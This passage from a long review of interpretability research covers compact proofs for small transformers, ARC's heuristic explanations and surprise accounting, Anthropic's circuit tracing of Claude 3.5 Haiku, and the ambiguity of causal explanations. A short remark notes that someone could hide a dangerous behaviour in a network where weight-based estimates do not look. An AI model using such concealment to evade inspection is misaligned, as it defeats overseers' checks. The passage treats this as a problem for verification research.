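| Proof | Cases | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 16,777,216 | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | about 179,000 | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated alike | at most about 6,300 | 2 million | 70.2% |

The bound in the last row also depends on avoiding impossible worst cases. Suppose one term in the score is k and another is −k, where k is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always zero, but minimizing each term separately gives −10, because it sets k to 0 in one term and 10 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one term into the other before minimizing. Without this step, the bound falls to 34.9 per cent.

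The reduction in computation grows quickly with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proof based on three different numbers took under two minutes and gave a bound of 88.4 per cent.

### What 102 kinds of proof showed

Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to the 151 networks: the brute-force proof, the proof based on three different numbers, and 100 variants of the shorter kind. To measure how much understanding a strategy uses, they counted its *unexplained dimensions*, the numbers one still has to look up or calculate without knowing why they have those values. The brute-force proof has 2³⁰ of them, one for each possible answer to each sequence. The proof based on three different numbers has about 2¹⁴, mostly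 the entries of the tables, and the shorter proofs have 2¹² or 2¹³.

Shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained. This is partly true by construction, since every unexplained number adds operations to the proof. The longest part of the short proofs is better evidence. It multiplies out the table V in full, and the researchers could not shorten it. They also understood this part least, because they did not know how the network stores a rule for copying 64 numbers in only 32 dimensions.

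More faithful explanations tended to give tighter bounds. Many of the short proofs replace the table A with a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention". Among the 151 networks, those that fit this pattern better tended to get tighter bounds from the same kind of proof. The correlation was modest, with an R² of 0.41 for the kind of proof where it was clearest.

Across all the strategies, however, the proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that even a good short account usually leaves something out. Their method therefore gives a curve of trade-offs between proof length and tightness of the bound, but no rule for how many operations a percentage point of accuracy is worth. They also admit that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about these networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score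 explanations found by other methods, which seems the right use for them.

### Errors that have no structure

The biggest obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call *compounding structureless errors*. The table A is the product of four matrices, and a short proof should avoid multiplying them out. So the researchers separated the main patterns in each matrix from a remainder that looks like noise, and then needed to bound how much the four remainders together could change the attention scores.

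The remainders' true effect is small. In the network studied most closely, they change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, on a scale where neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. (The network later divides by √32, which turns 7 into 1.24.) Getting the 1.85 limit requires multiplying out the matrices. One can avoid this by working out the most that each remainder could stretch a vector. These maximums are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and they give a limit of 43, or about six steps between neighbouring numbers. A measure of size that is quicker to calculate gives a limit of 2,732, or about 390 steps, although the whole range from 0 to 63 has only 63 steps.

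These limits are so high because they allow for the direction each matrix stretches most to be the direction the next one stretches most. The directions don't actually line up, but nobody knows how to show this with much less computation than the multiplication takes. Gross and colleagues found a better method, which gives a limit of 5.7 with some of the matrices multiplied out and 97 with none. The average bound on accuracy was about 68 per cent with the partial multiplication and 32 per cent without it.

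The gap between typical and worst cases widens as errors accumulate. If 100 independent errors are each +1 or −1, the size of their sum is typically about 10 and at worst 100. With 10,000 errors, it is typically about 100 and at worst 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the errors don't add up to the worst case. If so, better interpretability research would not remove the problem.

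### The network that learned modular addition

The transformers that find the largest number lack multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which most transformers have. Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This output function, called ReLU, makes MLPs hard to compress, because two matrix multiplications in a row can be merged into one, but not if a ReLU comes between them.

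Researchers have studied such layers most thoroughly in networks that add two numbers and give the remainder, as in the table modulo 113 that a nine-character rule could replace. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that one of these networks had learned. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds angles. For a modulus of 59, let k be 2π/59 times some whole number. The network represents a as the pair cos(ka), sin(ka), does the same for b, and combines them with identities such as

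cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

With a single k, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong one 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. The network therefore adds the scores from several values of k. One of the networks described below uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59. If all four counted equally, the right answer would score 4 and the best wrong answer about 1.9. In this idealised account, the right answer should still win without the last frequency, but by 3 to about 2.4. An experimenter who removed one frequency at a time and recorded only mistakes might conclude that none of them mattered.

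Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a variant that they named the "pizza" algorithm, and called the original the "clock". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. Their midpoint is

cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

so it lies in a direction that depends on half the sum, and the MLP has to double the angle. Neither team explained how an MLP does its part of the work. They described what went in and what came out, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by trying every input. By the standard of Gross and colleagues, trying every input shows no understanding of the layer at all.

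In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) opened this last box, in a pizza network with 512 neurons. They found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, a fixed shift of the angle. Its effect on the answers has a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. The exact area is

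∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right side is the clock's score. A pizza network multiplies it by the size of cos(k(a − b)/2), which comes from the averaging.

With this explanation, we can check how evenly the rectangles cover the circle instead of calculating a large table of results. Trying all 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs requires calculating about 1.8 million neuron outputs, whereas checking the widths and positions of the rectangles takes one pass through the 512 neurons. For the four frequencies, the actual error of the approximation is between 3 and 5 per cent, but the quick check guarantees only an upper bound of between 48 and 70 per cent. Errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this in a quick check. Their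 guarantee also covers only the MLP layer, not the accuracy of the whole network.

They trained 151 of these networks too. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. For 82 per cent of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the approximation was accurate to within 10 per cent.

By looking inside the MLP, Yip and colleagues also explained why the pizza formula fits the network's actual scores worse than the clock formula does (R² of 0.86 against 0.98), although the network was thought to use the pizza algorithm. They traced the difference to a weaker response that most neurons have at twice their main frequency. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and the pizza algorithm can't distinguish between the answers. The weaker response favours the right answer most strongly in those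 cases.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to rule out every way the parts of a network might interact, and it is often very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, when Hilton wrote, mathematicians had little doubt that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody could prove it.

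ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*. One assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship, then makes the best estimate. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating one in ten. For the noise in the attention scores, it means estimating the typical size of the combined error instead of its worst possible size. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, did this for the networks that find the largest number, and his estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proved bounds were. Unlike a proved bound, such an estimate may turn out to be wrong when someone notices another pattern.

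To compare heuristic explanations, ARC counts *surprise* in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

A coincidence with a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum. The sum has the same form as the two-part sum in minimum description length, and it expresses both of Gross and colleagues' measures in the same unit.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which always outputs TRUE. It has 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations, so if each output had been a coin toss, the surprise would be 256 bits. But the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that this gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107 bits.

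The circuit has two halves with matching layouts. The NOT gates follow a regular pattern across the 15 pairs of corresponding wires. Describing that pattern adds 15 bits and by itself saves almost nothing. But wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Specifying these seven matches adds seven bits, and together with the pattern of NOT gates they imply that the two halves always give opposite outputs. One output must then be TRUE, so the final OR is too. Nothing remains to be explained, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits. Hilton had built the circuit by copying a random half and reversing it, so he knew that there was no further pattern to find.

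Minimum description length would give a different answer if applied to the outputs alone. The rule "always TRUE" describes all 256 outputs in a few bits, but it contains nothing about the circuit. ARC takes the circuit as given and asks why it behaves as it does, which is closer to what people want from an explanation of a neural network. But the number of bits depends on what one assumes about the gates. Hilton assumed that each was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and other assumptions would change the total. It is much less obvious what to assume for a trained network.

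Surprise accounting also gives a sensible result for memorised facts. If a network has stored a list of unrelated facts, a look-up table may have the lowest total surprise, which would make it the best explanation possible. Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons might be an example.

### How far the two methods have scaled

By 2026 nobody had proved a useful bound on the overall performance of a language model in this way. One reason was that each network and task needed a new proof written by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a general method that would remove this step. The method uses a crosscoder, a program that learns to describe the activations in all of a network's layers with a single list of features. It then turns that description into a proof.

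The recipe runs into the same obstacle as before. If εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify an error and δₗ is the new error from describing that layer imperfectly. If every K were 2, an error of 0.01 at the start could grow to about 10 after ten layers. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, the recipe gave meaningful bounds within individual MLP layers but none for the model as a whole. The paper also reports progress on a smaller scale. In a follow-up study of networks that learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

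Other researchers have proved more limited results about larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents guarantees about mechanisms inside pretrained transformers, but each guarantee covers only small changes to one particular input. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) returns to modular addition, this time in MLP-only networks. It compares these networks with idealised versions built from square waves and cosines, and proves that the idealised versions become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons grows without limit.

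Surprise accounting has so far worked only on tiny networks. In January 2026 ARC released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* sets a strict standard for fully understanding one of them, requiring that the total surprise be no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The smallest network it discusses has ten parameters. It takes two numbers and outputs which is smaller, and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. The explanation divides the possible inputs into six regions and uses about 40 bits, 22 of them for a close match between two coefficients in two of the regions. Training probably had to produce that match, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

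The same approach more or less worked for a network with 32 parameters but failed for one with 432, far fewer than the billions in language models. The 432-parameter network finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy, and language models do such tasks easily. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the network's 16 neurons do. Some of them track the largest number so far while ignoring one position. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. However, it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design, or estimate the trained network's accuracy well from what it had learned.

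ARC now mostly uses a more practical test than surprise. An estimate based on a network's weights passes if it is more accurate than one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that passes this test for one class of networks. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat random sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which matters for safety because a failure that happens once in a billion inputs will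 almost certainly not appear in a sample of a million.

But these networks had random weights and no training. The assumption that nothing is related unless someone has pointed it out suits them very well, but suits trained networks much less. Someone who wanted to hide a dangerous behaviour in a network would try to hide the kind of structure that the estimate leaves out. Mike Winer of ARC notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Winer suggests that the record might be a series of programs that produce the network, from a short, very slow one, such as the training recipe, to longer, faster ones. He says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure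 in this way, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

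## Circuit maps of a commercial language model

ARC wants a complete account of each network it studies, but so far it has one only for networks with a few dozen parameters at most. The AI company Anthropic accepts much less complete accounts so that it can study larger networks. Its researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that the company released in October 2024. They explained one output at a time and checked their explanations by altering the model's activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Haiku.

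### Features in place of neurons

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a long list of activations for every token. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if their patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, a reading of either of the others gives cos 120° = −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. This works as long as few concepts are present at once.

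A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover these patterns. It rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the activations from the features. Training minimises

error in the rebuilt activations + λ × penalty for active features

This resembles the weighted sum that Queloz and Beckmann use for a good mental model, except that the penalty does not depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature that is inactive on a token adds nothing to the penalty for that token, so the dictionary can have millions of entries. Researchers then name each feature by reading passages that activate it.

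Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in a network but not how features there produce later features. Tracing this through an MLP layer is hard because each feature typically involves many of the layer's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this problem with *transcoders*. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

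Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For Haiku, they trained 30 million features on about 16 billion tokens, and an average of 235 were active on each token. Replacing the MLPs with these features produces what they call the *replacement model*.

The replacement model is a long description of Haiku. Each feature needs one weight for every activation it takes as input. If each layer had only 1,000 activations per token, these weights alone would come to 30 billion numbers. Any reduction in length has to come from describing only the few features that matter on a particular prompt.

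### Tracing one answer

For each prompt, the researchers adjust the replacement model so that its output exactly matches Haiku's. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and fix the attention weights at the values Haiku computed for that prompt. Because these adjustments guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted model to an approximation of a function near one point, which matches the function there but may diverge from it further away.

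With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature's total input is the sum of these effects. An *attribution graph* shows the active features as nodes and the effects as connections between them, running from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

Features also act through other features, so the researchers add up influence along every path. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Suppose, for illustration, that the answer gets 60 per cent of its input from a feature for saying "Austin", 20 per cent from a Texas feature and 20 per cent directly from a Dallas feature. Suppose also that the feature for saying "Austin" gets half of its input from Texas. The influence of Texas on the answer is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 =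 0.5. If Texas in turn gets all its input from Dallas, the influence of Dallas is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. In matrix form, if A holds the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The calculation ignores signs, so a feature that strongly suppresses the answer also counts as influential.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections. The researchers therefore keep only the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer, and then the connections responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of connections 500-fold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A person then sorts related features into groups. On a prompt containing "Digital",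 three features responded to the word in different contexts and letter cases, but only its first letter mattered to the answer, so the researchers treated them as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model could complete the prompt about Dallas in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which appears weaker.

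Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for the word "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers directly suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

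They then identified a group of features for California from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas group on the original prompt and activated the California group, Haiku output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not American states, though some needed stronger activation.

This is a good result by the standard of intervention success, and it includes forecasts of what should stay the same as well as what should change. Someone who thought the swap was equally likely to produce any of the other 49 state capitals would have needed log₂ 49 ≈ 5.6 bits to record the answer, while someone who trusted the graph would have needed almost none.

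### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. All the case studies they present come from this quarter, and they say that even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

The transcoder's normalised error in reconstructing MLP outputs was 21.7 per cent for Haiku and about 11.5 per cent for a smaller research model with 18 layers. The smaller model's unadjusted replacement, which had no error nodes, chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. On some prompts, the errors dominate. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace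 the source of the refusal.

Pruning the graphs loses more information. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a completeness score, which measures the share of the input to its important nodes that comes from features rather than from errors or pruned parts. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, one of 55 nodes scored 0.70 and one of 27 scored 0.58. Like the proofs of Gross and colleagues, the graphs become less accurate as they get shorter, and there is no rule for how short to make them.

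Fixing the attention weights also hides some of the most interesting steps. Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and answered "B". The graph shows that a feature active on the correct option promoted the letter B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. Anthropic has since extended the graphs to cover attention, although many questions about attention circuits remain open. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have also worked together to replicate and extend the original graphs.

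A graph also covers only one prompt, whereas a connectome covers a whole nervous system. Ameisen and colleagues tried to draw a map closer to a connectome, using the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But millions of features share the same channels, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, even pairs that are never active together. A large weight may therefore have no effect. The approach worked for two-digit addition, where the researchers could restrict the map to features that respond to sums, but they found the general map mostly hard to understand.

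### Why they called it biology

Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms nobody designed. They see their method as a microscope and expect a period of descriptive work before anyone finds the right abstractions. Their most consistent finding was that the model is complex, and even a simple answer apparently takes an overwhelmingly large graph to describe faithfully. Lazebnik had urged biologists to work more like engineers, but the Anthropic researchers turned to biology even though they can read every weight of their network.

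"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" treats its graphs as hypotheses, because they describe the replacement model, and tests them by intervening in Haiku. The researchers chose the names and groupings of features before measuring the effects, so they could not rename a feature to fit a result. They note that some agreement between the graphs and the interventions is automatic, because their technique holds the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

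The tests were also coarse in other ways. The researchers usually altered whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effects, and tried several layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues did run a broader check, ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. When they disturbed the adjusted replacement model and the original in the same way, their responses were fairly similar one layer later but diverged quickly over the following layers. The graphs therefore predict immediate effects better than distant ones, including effects on the model's answer.

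An example from arithmetic shows how easily one successful intervention can be overinterpreted. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and finds its last digit along another, where features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 together promote a sum ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. When they suppressed the features for the 9 instead, it changed to 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first result, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise against drawing much from the first.

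### A tiny network with 45,543 explanations

More than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

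For each circuit, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total. Even a single neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if only values above 1.5 do.

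Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They tested candidates with an *interchange intervention*, which involves running the network on two inputs, copying the chosen activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Two different algorithms for XOR passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

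As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't eliminate the ambiguity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with a backup copy of a mechanism does contain it twice. Some of the circuits may also differ only in connections that have little effect. The two algorithms are a more serious problem, because they have different intermediate steps and both passed. Preferring the simplest explanation also did not narrow the explanations to one.

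Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that uniqueness may not matter if every surviving explanation predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. But this reply covers only the kinds of change that someone has tested. To forecast the effects of a new kind, people have to choose an explanation, and the candidates may give different forecasts.

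The Anthropic work contains a small case of the same problem, although nobody can enumerate the circuits of Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues built two graphs for a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. The first used a separate ordinary transcoder for each layer, and the second used a cross-layer transcoder. The first graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the second, a single early layer replaced that path. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out any reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features from layer to layer, if that happens in the model.

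### Matching any network to any algorithm

The tests with interchange interventions are part of a theory called *causal abstraction*. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if one can translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the activations have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the variables. The translation matters because a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers usually restrict it to rotations of the activations and train the rotation until the interventions succeed.

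*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that the activations keep all the information about the input and that some setting of them can produce each possible output. The result holds because a powerful enough translation can do the algorithm's computation itself, by recovering the whole input from the activations, calculating whatever variable the algorithm uses, and looking up activations that will produce the required answer.

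Experiments showed the same problem in networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible translations for Pythia language models, some of which had random weights. The interventions succeeded 100 per cent of the time on the random models. Testing on random models is the sort of control that the paper on dead salmon recommends, and unrestricted causal abstraction fails it.

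Such a translation produces the desired effect without predicting anything, because training adjusts the intervention until the model gives the right answer. When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on names that were not in its training data, it mostly failed.

This objection applies less to the Haiku study because its features were trained to reproduce activations, and nobody adjusted them to make "Sacramento" appear. The researchers could still choose the layer and strength of each intervention, but an arbitrary translation would have given them far more freedom.

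*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that, although a network may implement a great many algorithms in a minimal sense, not every such match explains much. A match may be enough to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system. But people usually want to know what a system will do beyond the cases they have seen, so a good explanation should also be compact and help them predict behaviour in new circumstances. In the paper's example, a child sees two shapes and two faces, and has learned to say whether the shapes and the facial expressions are both matched or both mismatched. If an algorithm that uses a general idea of sameness explains her ability, she should still succeed when arrows pointing up and down replace the faces. If she fails, the algorithm never described her ability, however well it fitted the original test.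 This amounts to using compression, prediction and intervention together, because control over the system is too easy to achieve on its own.

### A linear map can invent a feature too

The general theorem doesn't apply if the translation is restricted to linear maps, which only rotate, stretch or skew the activations. Linear maps also gave more sensible results in the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, where the maps' success roughly matched how well the model had learned the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence of exceptions.

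It isn't a complete safeguard either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions into a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose a model records the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the number of the coming verb as n, which gives "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" have n = −1, and g has no effect on the verb. Now translate into two new coordinates:

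u = g and v = n − 2g

The sentence about the man has u = −1 and v = 1. If we copy u = 1 from the sentence about the woman, leave v unchanged and convert back to g and n, we get g = 1 and n = v + 2u = 3, so the model writes "are". Copying g alone would not have changed the verb, so gender appears to control it only because of the choice of coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues found such a feature in a real model, and then found a more plausible one. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open language model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a published benchmark had suggested that it might compute whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to locate this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found it. The researchers could make the model answer 81 instead of 91 to 27 + 64 by copying in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11.

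The researchers then removed the two directions that the map used. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing two random directions. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but far too small if addition depended on this step. The researchers admit that other parts of the model might have compensated. However, they could also use the same information about carrying to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, whereas a genuine carry should shift it only by ten.

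### Editing a fact somewhere else

People also hope to use circuit maps to decide where to change a model, but earlier work on stored facts suggests that the maps may not be a reliable guide for this. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*. They added noise to the name in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model could no longer answer. They then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought back "Seattle". Restoring certain middle MLP layers helped most, and the team developed a way to change a fact by editing the weights of one such layer.

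Peter Hase and colleagues tested the connection between locating a fact and editing it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced many facts individually and tried editing each one in different layers. They could often overwrite a fact in a layer other than the one where tracing had located it, and the tracing results were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. In one of several variants of the editing task, success showed some relationship with the tracing results, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

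Causal tracing may still be right about where the information is. Each layer of a transformer adds to the results of earlier layers, so an edit in one place can override a fact that comes from another. Tracing identifies which activations carry the answer with the present weights, whereas editing requires knowing which weights can be changed to give a new answer. Similarly, cutting the wire to a radio's loudspeaker silences the radio, but the music isn't stored in the wire. If a map doesn't predict the effects of edits, the success or failure of an edit shouldn't count as evidence for or against it.

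### From an effect to a role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out principles for what such findings justify. One is that showing that a part is causally relevant does not establish what it does. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers if researchers permanently destroy the region. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. Language models also compensate when researchers remove attention heads, and the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

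Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs and using that to make several predictions, including where and when effects should appear and what should stay the same. Their best example comes from mice preparing to move. Neurons in both halves of the brain hold the planned movement in their activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover in time. Together, the experiments showed that each half can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither could have shown alone. The tests of the Dallas graph are somewhat similar, since suppressing Dallas and suppressing "capital" weakened different features.

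Researchers usually report the share of interchange interventions that succeed. A share of 80 per cent could mean that an algorithm is roughly right for all inputs or exactly right for four in five. To identify the inputs for which the explanation holds, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into groups whose activations can be swapped successfully and trains a classifier to recognise the groups.

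Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without choosing between possible explanations. They make variants of each network by altering parts that its behaviour does not depend on. If the two networks work in the same way, the activations of one should resemble those of the other about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. The test, which gives a score from 0 to 1, separated six known algorithms well across 600 small transformers that implemented them. When the task was to complete sentences with the right name, pairs of models within the Pythia family averaged 0.73 or more, as did pairs within the GPT-2 family, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

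If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one that works in the same way. For the language models, though, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide which parts they could safely alter. That choice is uncertain when several incompatible circuits pass the same tests.

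## Splitting a language model's weights into short descriptions

Anthropic's researchers penalised features for being active but put no price on the size of the dictionary. In 2024 Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey had proposed counting bits instead. In *Interpretability as Compression* they treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send a network's activations to somebody else. For each token, the sender lists the active features and their strengths, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activations. If k features are active out of D, the message takes about

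k(B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits for a feature's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to say which feature it is.

### What a larger dictionary costs

One published dictionary for GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. Listing the active features and their strengths, at 7 bits per strength, takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. This comparison slightly overstates the dictionary's advantage, because the dictionary loses about 7 per cent of the variation in the activations.

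If the only goal were to have few active features, the best dictionary would have a separate entry for every passage of text. Only one feature would be active at a time, but it wouldn't show what different passages have in common. The paper calculates that this extreme would take 13,993 bits per token, which seems to be a mistake. There are 50,257¹²⁸ possible passages of 128 tokens, so naming one takes 1,999 bits, and the paper apparently multiplies this by 7 instead of adding 7. Adding 7, as the formula requires, gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405 but far below 5,376.

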